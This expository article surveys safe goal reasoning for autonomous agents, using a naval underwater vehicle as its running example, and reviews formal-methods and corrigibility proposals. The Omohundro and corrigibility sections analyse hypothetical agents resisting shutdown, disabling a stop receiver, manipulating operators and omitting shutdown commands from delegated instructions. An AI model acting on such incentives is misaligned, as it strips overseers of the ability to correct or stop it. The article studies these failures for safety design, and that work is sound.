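# Safe goal reasoning: making agents that choose their own goals dependable in human teams and on their own

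## What a goal-reasoning agent is and where its goal changes can go wrong

Goal reasoning is the study of software agents that choose their own goals and can change them while they act. In this literature, an agent is a program that takes in observations and acts on the world, often by steering a robot or a vehicle, and a goal describes a state of the world that the agent tries to bring about. A goal-reasoning agent usually starts with goals given by a person, the operator, who may then oversee it. It can then form new goals and reorder, suspend or drop the ones it has. In *Goal Reasoning*, a survey of his group's work at the US Naval Research Laboratory, Aha (2018) describes this as a continual process of reasoning about goals that may end in a change of goal.

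An agent's ability to change its own goals is useful when something happens that its designers did not foresee, but it also means the agent can end up pursuing something its operator never wanted.

### How it differs from ordinary planning

A classical planner takes a starting state, a goal state and a model of the available actions, and returns a plan, a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. In the textbook version, nothing monitors the plan as it runs, and the agent cannot change the goal. Researchers loosened these assumptions long ago. In continual planning, the operator can add goals during the run, and in oversubscription planning, the planner must choose among goals because it cannot achieve them all. Goal reasoning also lets the agent decide what to aim for. Formally, this can be a small extension of classical planning, and Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues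 identify the minimal changes that allow an agent to change its goals during execution.

In a paper in the workshop collection *Goal Reasoning*, edited by Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila (2013), Robert Bobrow and colleagues describe a simulated car that hits a patch of ice in the middle of a turn while following a route through a city grid. If its goal stays fixed on the route, the controller responds to the loss of traction by turning the wheel further, and the car crashes into the building on the far corner. With a goal-changing layer switched on, the agent suspends the route goal and prioritizes two safety goals, to regain control and to avoid a crash. It steers in the direction of the skid, brakes, misses the turn and comes to a stop. Then it resumes the route goal and computes a new path.

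Some planning researchers think modern planning techniques can reproduce this behaviour without a separate mechanism for goals. The dispute matters less for safety than it might seem, because under either description the car stops doing what it was told to do and starts doing something else without asking.

Aha gives two conditions under which goal reasoning is useful. The first is that the operator is not always reachable, since an operator who was always available could direct the agent. The second is that nobody can write down a complete function from situations to goals, $F_g: S \rightarrow G$, where $S$ is the set of situations the agent might meet and $G$ the set of possible goals. With such a function, the agent could just look up its goal. In complex environments, actions fail, opportunities turn up and outside events intervene, and Aha and colleagues argue in their preface that engineers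 cannot feasibly encode the right goal for every state that might result. Goal reasoning is of no use where nothing happens that warrants a change of goal.

These two conditions make it harder to ensure that the agent is safe. If engineers cannot list the right goal for every situation, they also cannot check the agent's choice for every situation. If the operator is out of reach, nobody can catch a bad choice when the agent makes it.

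### Goal-driven autonomy

The simplest model in the Naval Research Laboratory's work is goal-driven autonomy (GDA). It begins with a planner that produces a plan, $\langle a_1, \ldots, a_n \rangle$, and a matching list of expectations, $\langle \chi_1, \ldots, \chi_n \rangle$. Each expectation describes the states the agent should be in after the corresponding action. The planner uses a model of the environment that covers both the agent's actions and exogenous events, which the agent does not cause. GDA does not assume that this model is complete or correct. As the plan runs, the agent repeats four steps.

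1. Discrepancy detection: the agent compares what it observes after an action with what it expected to observe. A difference between the two is a discrepancy.
2. Explanation generation: the agent hypothesises a cause for the discrepancy.
3. Goal formulation: from the discrepancy, the explanation and the current state, the agent produces a new goal.
4. Goal management: the agent updates its set of pending goals and selects the one that goes to the planner next.

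GDA specifies the order of the steps but not the algorithms that carry them out. One GDA agent may formulate goals with a few hand-written rules, while another uses a function that it learned by trial and error in a video game. So an operator who knows only that an agent uses GDA can predict very little about how it will behave.

### The goal lifecycle

GDA does not explicitly represent constraints on a goal and has no procedure for a goal whose plan proves unworkable. Aha's group built a fuller model, the goal lifecycle, to fill those gaps. It pairs each goal with a set of constraints and moves the pair through a series of stages.

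In *Towards Using Promises for Multi-Agent Cooperation in Goal Reasoning* (Swoboda, Hofmann and colleagues, 2022), an agent first formulates a goal, which means only that the goal may be relevant. The agent selects the goal once the prerequisites hold and the resources are available. It then expands the goal by generating one or more plans with their expectations, and commits to one plan. Next, it dispatches the goal by starting to execute the plan and fixing the criteria for judging progress. If monitoring turns up a discrepancy, the agent evaluates the goal. A goal is finished once the agent has completed it or given it up as failed.

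After evaluation, the agent may also decide that the discrepancy is harmless and continue. Otherwise, it can repair the plan, re-expand the goal by generating new plans for it, or defer the goal. Each of these last three options returns the goal to an earlier stage before execution resumes.

The group's disaster-relief simulation, Goal Reasoning with Information Measures (GRIM), illustrates these moves. Two vehicles have to search an airport and two office buildings for an important person. Each search goal limits how much uncertainty may remain at a given time, and GRIM measures that uncertainty by the length of search pattern still to cover. When progress falls to the worst case the plan allowed for, GRIM evaluates the goal. If the search is complete or has broken the goal's constraints, GRIM drops the goal. If the vehicles are only outside the plan's bounds, GRIM may repair the plan by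 adjusting its parameters, or re-expand the goal and commit to a new plan.

### Goal change in two lines of notation

Michael Cox, another researcher in the field, proposed a compact formal model of goal change, which Aha adopts:

$$\beta(s, g) \rightarrow g'$$

$$\Delta = \{\delta \mid \delta : G \rightarrow G\}$$

The function $\beta$ takes the current state $s$ and the current goal $g$ and returns a goal $g'$, which may be new. The set $\Delta$ holds the transformations that the agent can apply to a goal, such as leaving it alone, deleting it or replacing it with a subgoal. The agent may apply several in a row, so that $g' = \delta_n(\ldots \delta_2(\delta_1(g)))$.

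Suppose a robot has to build a tower of blocks held together with mortar. The mortar runs out, and the robot generalises its goal from "stably on" to "on". The tower it then builds without mortar is better than no tower if the operator wanted height, but worse than none if somebody is going to stand on it. Nothing in $\beta$ distinguishes the two cases. The definition allows any member of $G$ as the result, and it doesn't limit how far a series of small transformations can move the goal from the one the operator gave.

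### An underwater vehicle that changes its mind

The running example is an underwater survey vehicle that Wilson, McMahon and colleagues (2018) at the Naval Research Laboratory equipped with a GDA agent, in work they call preliminary. Underwater vehicles fit Aha's two conditions well. They can be out of contact with their operators for long periods, weeks in some missions, and their sonar gives them a poor picture of surroundings that may include fishing nets, mines, currents and other vessels.

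The vehicle is an Iver2, a light commercial model that weighs 19 kilograms and travels at up to about two metres per second. The agent runs on a single-core processor on board and sends commands to a separate motion controller, IvP Helm, which sets heading, speed and depth and avoids collisions. The vehicle's console software processes the raw sensor data, and the agent builds its picture of the world from the results.

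The mission has three goals typical of mine clearance: reach a starting point, survey a region by driving back and forth across it, and return to the launch point. The simulation also includes a surface vessel that the agent does not expect. The vessel always makes engine noise. In some runs it also emits active sonar pings, which in this scenario count as a sign that the vessel is hunting the underwater vehicle.

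Suppose the vehicle is partway through its survey when a ping arrives. The discrepancy detector compares the list of facts the agent expected with the list it observed, finds the ping only in the second, and reports a discrepancy. The explanation generator then searches for an event that would explain the ping and concludes that a hostile vessel is within range. (From engine noise alone, it would conclude only that some vessel is within range, and the agent would form no new goal.) A rule then formulates the goal of reaching a designated safe point and gives it a high priority number. The goal manager ranks all the goals by priority, which puts the retreat above the survey, and the planner plans a route to the safe point, where the vehicle circles.

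When the pings stop, the explanation generator infers that no hostile vessel remains in the region, and the agent returns to its survey. The agent makes both goal changes without waiting for a human. It made the intended choice in all of the group's early trials, which were few and simple.

### Where the same event can go wrong

Each of the four steps can fail, and so can the return to the original goal.

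The agent may miss the discrepancy, either because the sonar processing labels a ping as engine noise or because the comparison with expectations fails. Sensors are noisy, so the vehicle's planner attaches a range of acceptable values to each numerical expectation, and readings inside the range don't count as discrepancies. The researchers set wide ranges, which worked in calm water, but a wide range can also hide a real deviation. Expectations can also leave too much out. *Goal Reasoning with Goldilocks and Regression Expectations* warns that a GDA agent whose expectations are too narrow may fail to detect discrepancies when it needs to. When the agent does detect a discrepancy, it must still judge whether to respond. Kondrakunta and Gogineni, in *Toward Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*, separate an anomaly, which is any mismatch between expected and observed states,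 from a problem, which is an anomaly that the agent needs to address. The vehicle treats engine noise as only an anomaly and pings as a problem, so it would treat a hostile vessel that approached without pinging as neutral.

A wrong explanation is harder to notice from outside, because every later step can work correctly. The designers decided that pings mean hostility, so a harmless boat with an active sonar would send the vehicle into retreat. The inference that ends the retreat is even less reliable. The agent takes silence to mean that no hostile vessel is in the region, but a vessel that has switched off its sonar and stayed put sounds the same as one that has left. A similar ambiguity arises when Bobrow's car is on ice and its brakes stop having their usual effect. The ice might be responsible, or the brakes might have broken, and each explanation calls for a different repair to the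 agent's model of the world.

Even when its explanation is correct, the agent can formulate a goal outside operator intent, meaning what the operator wants achieved and avoided, including whatever the command left unsaid. The present vehicle is fairly safe from this error because its designers wrote the retreat rule themselves. But it has very few goals to choose from, and the group planned to add others, such as patrolling a region, gathering information about objects it meets and reporting events to its operators. In *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Wilson and Aha (2021) list questions that a more capable agent should consider when a vessel intrudes, including whether to try to identify the type of vessel and how much collision risk the manoeuvring would add. One operator might welcome a closer look, but an operator whose mission depends on staying unnoticed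 would object strongly and may never have thought to forbid it.

The agent may also prioritize its goals badly. Wilson and Aha write that their earlier model neither used nor computed accurate estimates of the resources a plan would need when it selected a goal, and they call its selection strategy "reactive and myopic". It picked the next goal without assessing the effect on later ones. A vehicle that goes off to learn more about a passing vessel needs to know whether it will have enough power left for the survey, and the earlier agent had no way to take that into account. The same problem arises when the vehicle retreats. Each choice can look sensible at the time and still contribute to making the whole mission impossible.

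Finally, the agent may never resume the goal it suspended. In the scenario, the survey resumes because the pings stop and the agent interprets the silence correctly. If the pings continued for hours, or the sonar processing kept reporting them by mistake, the retreat would keep its high priority and the vehicle could circle at the safe point until its battery ran down. Even if the agent does resume its goal, the old plan may no longer work. The car that slid past its turning needed a new route to the same destination. For an underwater vehicle, the most important goal to protect is probably the last one, returning to the launch point. Aha recalls that in 2010 the US Navy lost four autonomous underwater vehicles, together worth a million dollars, during a training exercise and found them only after an intense search.

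### A failure that the reasoning agent could not see

One failure in the group's own tests of GDA on an underwater vehicle fits the first of these types, but it began outside the reasoning agent. At one point the low-level software controlling the vehicle could not correctly determine how the vehicle was moving. The vehicle strayed far from its intended path, and the software did not report this to the GDA agent.

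All four steps depend on other software's reports of the state. If those reports are wrong or incomplete, the agent can compare, explain, formulate and rank correctly and still fail to detect that it is off course. A proof that the goal reasoner follows its rules would not have helped. The researchers saw the episode as a reason for more robust goal selection, which might let an agent respond to such failures by itself. That seems right only if the agent's inputs contain some sign of the failure, for example from a second, independent estimate of position.

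### Language-model agents

Language-model agents, in which a large language model acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, resemble these symbolic agents in that they set intermediate goals. An agent that has to fix a fault in a program may decide that it first needs to install a missing component, then abandon that aim for another when the installation fails, although nobody specified either step. A symbolic agent stores its goals explicitly, together with their constraints, their relations to one another and the tasks for achieving them, as Swoboda and colleagues describe. An engineer can print the list of pending goals at any moment and, in an agent like the underwater vehicle's, find the rule that produced each one. A language model's goals are implicit in its instructions, in the text it has generated so far and in internal numerical activity that researchers can only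 partly interpret. Many of these agents write out plans or to-do lists, but these are also text that the model has generated, and they are not guaranteed to match whatever drives the next action. The ways of failing described above all have counterparts in language-model agents, but it is much harder to work out which of them has occurred.

### The problem in Aha's terms

Aha warns that goal reasoning is "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained". He asks for a guarantee that an agent's changes of objective, plan or action will be consistent with operator intent, both when an operator oversees the agent directly and when the agent acts autonomously.

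Most goal-reasoning agents obey the operator's commands while the operator is available. They may consider other objectives only in a fully autonomous mode, and then only within the limits of operator intent. A person overseeing the agent can veto a bad goal if the agent reveals it in time and the person understands it. An agent that will be out of contact must have its limits built in before it leaves, and those limits must cover situations that nobody has predicted.

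Aha adds that learning makes this harder. An agent that revises its models of the environment and of other agents during a mission may choose goals differently from the agent its engineers tested. He offers no solution in the survey but calls for research into best practices for safe goal reasoning, so that people can deploy such agents with confidence both in human teams and on their own.

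## What earlier work on safe AI design proposes

When Aha calls for research into safe goal reasoning, he cites Steve Omohundro's *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014) and Emil Vassev's *Safe artificial intelligence and formal methods* (2016). Both rely on formal methods, which involve describing a system mathematically and proving statements about it. Two other proposals, corrigibility and guaranteed safe AI, come from researchers who worry about much more capable systems. None of the four was designed for goal-reasoning agents, so a designer has to work out how each one is affected when the agent can change its goals.

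### Why rational systems might share harmful subgoals

Omohundro begins with the pressures on engineers. In February 2013 he published a series of blog posts that draw on a preprint of the paper, including *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*. Another post, *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, considers the designer of Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. Each interception uses two missiles at $50,000 each, while the incoming rocket may cost a few hundred dollars and be about to land in an empty field. "Prevent all harm" is therefore a poor goal, and the system has to weigh expected harm against expected cost. Economists represent such trade-offs with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and a rational system chooses the action with the highest expected utility. When mistakes can kill people, designers have strong reasons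 to build a system that comes close to choosing this way.

Omohundro then considers a rational system with a harmless goal, such as winning as many chess games as possible against good players. A chess robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. Copies of itself would protect it against damage, and having more money and computing power, and using both more efficiently, would improve its play. The robot would also resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers, since it would then play less chess. Omohundro calls these subgoals drives because a system will act on them unless something explicitly counteracts them.

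Omohundro applies that last drive to the utility function, the standard by which a system ranks outcomes, so it need not conflict with goal reasoning, where agents change their goals all the time. The underwater vehicle's survey and retreat are temporary tasks, not a utility function. If a goal-reasoning agent had a utility function, its goal changes would serve that function, and the drives would appear as newly formulated goals. For example, if the vehicle formulated goals by searching for anything that raised its expected survey coverage, it might adopt the goal of avoiding the recovery boat, because recovery ends the survey. The real vehicle can't do this, since its designers wrote its few goal rules by hand.

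Omohundro's drives follow from rationality only with further assumptions about what the system values. His formula assigns utility to whole sequences of sensor inputs. If those inputs record the system's own actions, some utility function fits any behaviour, including that of a robot that lets anyone unplug it. The drives are strongest when more of something is always better, as with "as many games as possible". An agent that has to survey one region once has weaker reasons to accumulate resources, though extra battery power could still raise its chance of finishing. On his website, Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro accepts that the drives don't apply to some "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but considers these irrelevant to most real systems.

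Computation is another obstacle, because a straightforward calculation of the best action takes on the order of $N S^N A^N$ steps, where $N$ is the number of time steps, $S$ the number of possible inputs and $A$ the number of possible actions. If all three numbers are ten, that is $10^{21}$ steps. Real systems must therefore approximate. Omohundro replies that sufficiently powerful approximations still have the drives, and that weaker systems will try to improve themselves until they can act on them. He assumes that these weaker systems can already represent self-improvement as an aim, which a rule-based agent on a single-core processor cannot do. The argument therefore seems convincing as a warning about capable, open-ended maximisers, but much less so as a prediction about every autonomous system. For goal-reasoning agents, the risk grows with how freely they search for new goals.

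### Provable limits and the scaffolding strategy

Omohundro proposes starting with systems that can do very little. Engineers would first build a formal model of the hardware and programming environment. They would then prove within that model that the program runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources, shuts down reliably in specified conditions and limits its self-improvement so that these constraints continue to hold. In principle, such proofs apply for any utility function. This makes them attractive for goal reasoning, because the agent could adopt a new goal without invalidating them.

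However, a proof about a model doesn't cover what the model leaves out. Omohundro gives the example of two virtual machines, simulated computers that are supposed to be isolated from each other on the same hardware. Researchers showed that one machine could extract a secret decryption key from the other through traces in the processor's instruction cache. A system with an incentive to break its constraints would look for such gaps. Omohundro therefore wants systems whose utility functions favour obeying the constraints, as well as external proofs that the systems obey them. He doesn't trust the utility function alone, because a system might fail to find an action that satisfies the constraints, or might understand them differently from its designers.

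Omohundro also thinks engineers can at best put strict bounds on the probability of a bad outcome in a physical system, where a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory. His general fallback is to have the system shut down when any environmental parameter leaves a tightly specified range. This suits a program in a data centre better than a vehicle at sea, which would drift if it shut down in an unusually strong current.

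The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is his plan for getting from these narrow systems to powerful ones. A half-built stone arch is unstable, so ancient builders put up a wooden form first and removed it once the arch could stand. Slides from his company, Self-Aware Systems' *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011), set out how the stages would begin:

1. Engineers build limited systems with provable safety properties on today's standard hardware.
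2. People use these systems to model human values and forms of governance, and to design a "global immune system" against dangerous machines. They also use them to design new hardware that is easier to model formally.
3. The early systems help to construct safety proofs for a more powerful and less limited successor.
4. The successor does the same for the system after it, with fewer limits each time.

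The early stages are much better defined than the later ones. In *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015), Omohundro lists simple properties to prove at the start, including a ban on autonomous replication. He says specifying safety is harder for advanced systems that engage directly with the world, and he defers his approach to that problem. The underwater vehicle engages with the world from its first dive. Errors could also accumulate, because a correct proof can carry a badly chosen safety property from one system to the next.

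### Vassev's method for finding the requirements

Vassev, a software engineer at the Irish research centre Lero, writes mostly about how engineers should arrive at a statement to prove. His *Requirements Engineering for Self-Adaptive Systems with ARE and KnowLang* (2015) describes Autonomy Requirements Engineering (ARE), which Lero developed in a joint project with the European Space Agency. He and his colleagues have tried ARE on examples including the agency's BepiColombo mission.

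Engineers begin with a model of the system's goals. For each goal, they record who or what carries it out, what it acts on and why it matters. They also record environmental constraints and the links between goals. They then go through a generic list of autonomy requirements for each goal, covering what the system must know and monitor, which parts of it can adapt and how robust it must be. From this they derive self-managing objectives, which support the original goal or replace it when something threatens it. For each objective, they write a scenario that describes the conditions and the sequence of actions that would achieve it.

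Finally, the engineers write the result in KnowLang, a formal language for representing knowledge. A KnowLang knowledge base holds concepts, facts, rules and constraints, and can attach probabilities to the relations between concepts. The system queries it with ASK operators and updates it with TELL operators. Policies link situations to actions. For example, a policy might switch the underwater vehicle's objective from surveying to retreating to the safe point when an active ping occurs. An engineer using the method might add an alternative objective, such as surveying the far side of the region first, and would have to consider how much battery each option leaves for the trip home.

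Vassev describes a related procedure for writing safety requirements in *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Engineers identify the hazards, work out how the system could get from a safe state to an accident, identify the capabilities it needs to stay safe, and derive requirements that prevent the hazard or reduce the damage. For a self-driving car, one resulting rule would be to slow to 20 miles per hour near children or a school.

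If the engineers do all this well, they can trace each planned change of objective back to a goal and formally check the behaviour they specified, but only for the changes they thought of. Vassev accepts that nobody can identify every alternative at design time and that the system will sometimes have to discover new ones while running, which he calls "complex and error-prone". Exploring the alternatives in advance makes this less frequent, but can't eliminate it in the environments where goal reasoning is most useful, since Aha argues for using it there because nobody can list them all.

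Vassev also acknowledges that no method can guarantee 100% safety and that people can introduce errors when they translate requirements into logic, so testing remains necessary. Model checking, an automatic search through the states a system can reach, becomes impractical as concurrent processes multiply the states. Ten processes with ten states each have up to $10^{10}$ combinations. Engineers can merge states to shrink the model, but the smaller model may not represent the system adequately. Vassev thinks that current methods can't formalise ethics, feelings or cultural differences either. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, also published in 2016, describes five challenges for formal verification.

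Vassev concedes in the interview that soft goals, which a system can satisfy only to some degree, are difficult and often impossible to formalise for verification. Yet ARE treats robustness and resilience as soft goals, so some of the qualities that an adaptive system most needs are among the hardest to prove. When the interviewer asks how much safety formal methods add, Vassev estimates, from intuition rather than data, that better requirements, earlier detection of flaws and better test cases might together give "up to 99%".

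### Corrigibility and the incentive to resist

An agent may stay within every limit its engineers proved and still have a reason to stop its operator from correcting it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) try to design an agent without that reason. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or switch it off. It must also avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures or report them, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it builds new subsystems.

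An agent that maximises a fixed utility function $U$ is not corrigible by default. Suppose its programmers meant it to maximise $U^*$ but gave it $U$ by mistake. Even if the agent learns this, it still judges the correction by $U$, and it will usually achieve less $U$ if it switches to maximising $U^*$. A penalty for deception doesn't remove the agent's incentive to prevent the correction, so the agent has a reason to look for ways of influencing the programmers that the penalty doesn't cover.

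Soares and colleagues are also not satisfied with making the agent uncertain about its utility function, an idea that the later off-switch game develops. They imagine an agent that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction and learns from them what that involves. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people by switching it off.

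Their model of the problem has three steps. The agent takes an action $a_1$, observes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and takes a final action $a_2$. One utility function, $U_N$, rewards normal work, and another, $U_S$, rewards shutting down. The simplest combination uses $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ if somebody does.

An example with invented numbers for the underwater vehicle shows why that fails. Suppose the survey is worth 10, shutting down is worth 0, and the operator will send a stop command with probability 0.3. If the vehicle keeps its receiver on, its expected utility is $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7$. If disabling the receiver reduces utility by 1 but rules out a stop command, the vehicle gets 9, so a maximiser disables the receiver. If shutting down were worth 40, the vehicle's expected utility would be 19 from working normally but 40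 from behaving so badly that the operator was certain to stop it. In this example, a shutdown value of 10 removes both incentives.

Utility indifference, a technique that Soares and colleagues adapt from Stuart Armstrong, makes this adjustment automatically:

$$U(a_1, o, a_2) = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1, o, a_2) & \text{if } o \notin \text{Press} \\ U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + f(a_1) & \text{if } o \in \text{Press} \end{cases}$$

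$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid o \notin \text{Press}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid o \in \text{Press}; a_1]$$

Here $o$ is what the agent observes and Press is the set of observations in which somebody has pressed the button. The first term of $f$ gives the agent the utility it would have expected from carrying on, and the second cancels the utility it expects from shutting down. Both cases then have the same expected value, so the agent won't give up any utility to make a press more or less likely. In the vehicle example, leaving the receiver on is now worth 10 and disabling it is worth 9. The agent still shuts down when somebody presses the button, because $f$ doesn't depend on $a_2$ and so can't affect the final choice.

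However, an indifferent agent chooses its first action as if nobody will ever press the button, so it will sacrifice nothing to keep the shutdown mechanism working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines obey a shutdown command takes any extra time, the agent leaves that feature out. A goal-reasoning vehicle that delegated part of a survey to another vehicle would have the same reason to omit the stop command from its instructions.

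The formula also rewards what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button isn't pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the formula gives this plan a value of 10, even though the coin is no more likely to land heads than before. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to destructive behaviour after bad luck, so that people would press the button for it.

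Soares and colleagues think that treating hypothetical outcomes differently might fix the second problem. They consider the first harder because it follows from the compensation that is central to the method. They also point out that "shut down" is hard to define. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people by stopping immediately, and an underwater vehicle beneath a shipping lane might be safer if it moved away before surfacing.

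Goal changes make the balance harder to maintain, because the compensation has to match the value the agent currently expects from carrying on, which can change a lot during operation. If the vehicle replaced its survey with a goal it valued more, compensation calculated for the survey would be too small, and the vehicle would again have a reason to avoid the stop command. This is not yet a problem for a simple vehicle. Soares and colleagues say that less powerful agents are straightforward to shut down with a button, and that the difficulty begins when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code or manipulating people.

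### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Omohundro and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, ideally with a proof that others can check.

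They argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence, because testers may miss serious faults. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

For the underwater vehicle, a specification might require that it always have enough battery power to reach the launch point. The world model could allow for a current from any direction up to some maximum speed. Before the vehicle executed a plan, the verifier would check that it could still return in the worst case the model allows. This suits goal reasoning well because the check applies to the plan whatever goal produced it. For the same reason, a vehicle would pass even if it abandoned its survey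 at the first faint noise and went straight back.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson criticizes the world model. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that no engineered system in the physical world has guarantees as strong as those that advocates of formal verification hope for. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that the program wouldn't fail through internal bugs, but not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only around 20% of the failure risk to software. He also doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. In 2022, simulating a single minimal cell for 20 minutes was close to the limit of what researchers could do, and predicting exactly how a new virus would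 harm someone would require a model of the whole body.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows what the temperature will be. The model therefore needs to be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows every behaviour that could really happen. Such a model doesn't need complete data about starting conditions. The guarantee may also be weaker than certainty, for example a proof that the probability of some failure is at most 1%. If observations depart from the model during operation, a runtime monitor can hand control to a more conservative backup.

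This answers Dickson's demand for exact models, but somebody still has to justify the range. Oceanographers may be able to set a defensible upper limit on the currents in a survey area, but it is much harder to set one on the behaviour of another vessel's crew. If the designers widen the range to cover anything the crew might do, the verifier may reject every useful plan.

Some of the disagreement about formal verification is over how much its advocates want to prove. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro argues that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, since they can design new ones to be verifiable. One commenter objects that this works only for some properties. A programmer could prove that two motors never run in opposite directions at once, but a proof that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server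 would have to cover everything the program might affect. Omohundro also says he focuses on protecting infrastructure such as software, cryptography and hardware against AI attacks, which is a narrower aim than proving that a generally intelligent agent will behave well.

Dalrymple led the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems to use its tools and would broaden the tools themselves, explaining that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now concentrates on a mathematical assurance toolkit and its use in cybersecurity, with Nora Ammann as director and Dalrymple as an adviser. ARIA opened another funding round in September 2026. Cybersecurity is a sensible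 place to try the idea because a formal model can match software far more closely than it can match the sea, but success there would be only weak evidence that the approach works for a vehicle.

Agents that contain neural networks are also difficult to verify because people state requirements in high-level terms, while the representations inside a network are low-level. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) describes this gap and proposes using foundation models, which are large models trained for general purposes, to help assure such systems. An engineer who wants to verify that a vehicle never approaches a fishing boat, for instance, first needs a definition of "fishing boat" that applies to the network's inputs or internal activity.

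### What a designer has to know in advance

| Proposal | About the goal | About the environment | About the operator's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro's early provable limits | Nothing | How the hardware and software behave | Which resources and conditions are acceptable |
| Vassev's ARE and KnowLang | The main goals and their alternatives | The situations that threaten each goal | Which alternative is better in each situation |
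| Utility indifference | A utility function for normal work, possibly flawed | The likely results of each action | What counts as a safe shutdown |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Nothing | A range that includes all relevant behaviour | Which effects are unacceptable |

The two proposals that don't require knowing the agent's goal handle goal changes best, but for the same reason they provide no way to distinguish a good change from a bad one. Vassev's method does provide a way, if the engineers foresaw the situation. Utility indifference helps a goal-reasoning agent least, because it assumes a stable utility function and fails to preserve shutdown even when the function is stable.

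The underwater vehicle's designers know its hardware well and the local currents roughly, but they know only some of what the operator wants. They could reasonably prove that the vehicle will stay within set depth and battery limits whatever goal it chooses, use Vassev's method for the threats they can foresee, and keep the stop command outside the ranking of goals so that no new goal can outrank it. They would still have to decide whether the vehicle may leave its survey to inspect a passing vessel.

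## Deciding which goals the agent may form and how it chooses among them

The underwater vehicle's designers can decide before launch whether it may leave its survey to inspect a passing vessel. One way is to list the goals it may adopt without asking. The range of goals on the list largely determines how autonomous the vehicle is. Sifakis (2026) measures autonomy this way in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, where a car that can overtake and handle intersections is more autonomous than one that only keeps to its lane.

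A list of names isn't enough, because the same goal can be right in one situation and wrong in another. The operator wants the vehicle to retreat from a hostile vessel, but not to circle at the safe point until its battery is flat. The goal lifecycle already pairs each goal with constraints, so designers can write such conditions there. An invented list for the vehicle, with one goal that still needs approval, might look like this:

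| Goal | Conditions | Operator's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Survey the assigned region | Enough charge to finish the next line and return | Given at launch |
| Retreat to the safe point | Recent active pings; two hours at most | Not needed |
| Surface and report | No vessel within two kilometres | Not needed |
| Inspect a passing vessel | At least 500 metres away; 5% of the battery at most | Needed each time |
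| Return to the launch point | Survey finished, retreat limit reached or charge down to the reserve | Not needed |

The two-hour limit stops false pings from holding the vehicle at the safe point forever. After two hours the vehicle goes home, and the operator loses the rest of the survey even if the hostile vessel leaves a minute later.

Operators should also approve some changes to the goals they gave. Ranking the survey below a retreat for an hour is easy to reverse, but deleting or weakening the survey may not be. In the mortar example, only the person who wanted the tower knows whether the weaker goal is acceptable. Because an agent can make many small changes, it should compare each new version of a goal with the operator's original. Ten successive 10% cuts to the survey area might each look minor, but together they would leave only about 35% of it.

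Requiring approval works only if somebody can answer in time. The vehicle has to surface to contact its operator, which takes time and makes it visible, and the vessel may be gone before a reply arrives. Designers therefore have to specify what the agent does if no reply comes. Treating silence as a refusal is the safer default, but in practice it forbids any urgent goal that needs approval. If the operator would want some inspections, it's better to approve them before launch under stated conditions.

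### Invariants and goals that end

Sifakis separates invariant goals, which an agent must always respect and never completes, from transient goals, which it can set aside once reached. For a car, avoiding collisions is an invariant goal, while parking and charging the battery to 80% are transient. An agent needs both kinds, since the underwater vehicle could satisfy its invariant goals by staying in port.

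Designers can sometimes choose whether to make a concern a ranked goal or an invariant. If "save power" is an ordinary goal with a priority, a sufficiently important survey will outrank it, perhaps until the vehicle can't get home. If it is instead an invariant that the charge never falls below the amount needed to return, the agent has to reject any plan expected to break it, however valuable the survey is. A concern belongs among the invariants if the operator would never trade it away, and in the ranking otherwise.

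Each invariant also removes plans that might have been useful, and the agent can't relax it even on the rare occasion when everyone would want it to. Some invariants are impossible to guarantee because they depend on what others do. The vehicle can't ensure that it always stays at least 100 metres from another vessel, since the other crew can steer towards it. It can avoid choosing a course that crosses a vessel's predicted path, a weaker condition that it can meet through its own decisions.

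### Damage on the way to a permitted goal

An agent can do damage while pursuing a permitted goal. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagine a robot that fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway, and a software agent that brings disk use below 90% by deleting irreplaceable files. They propose two kinds of condition for a planner, "dont-disturb" and "restore".

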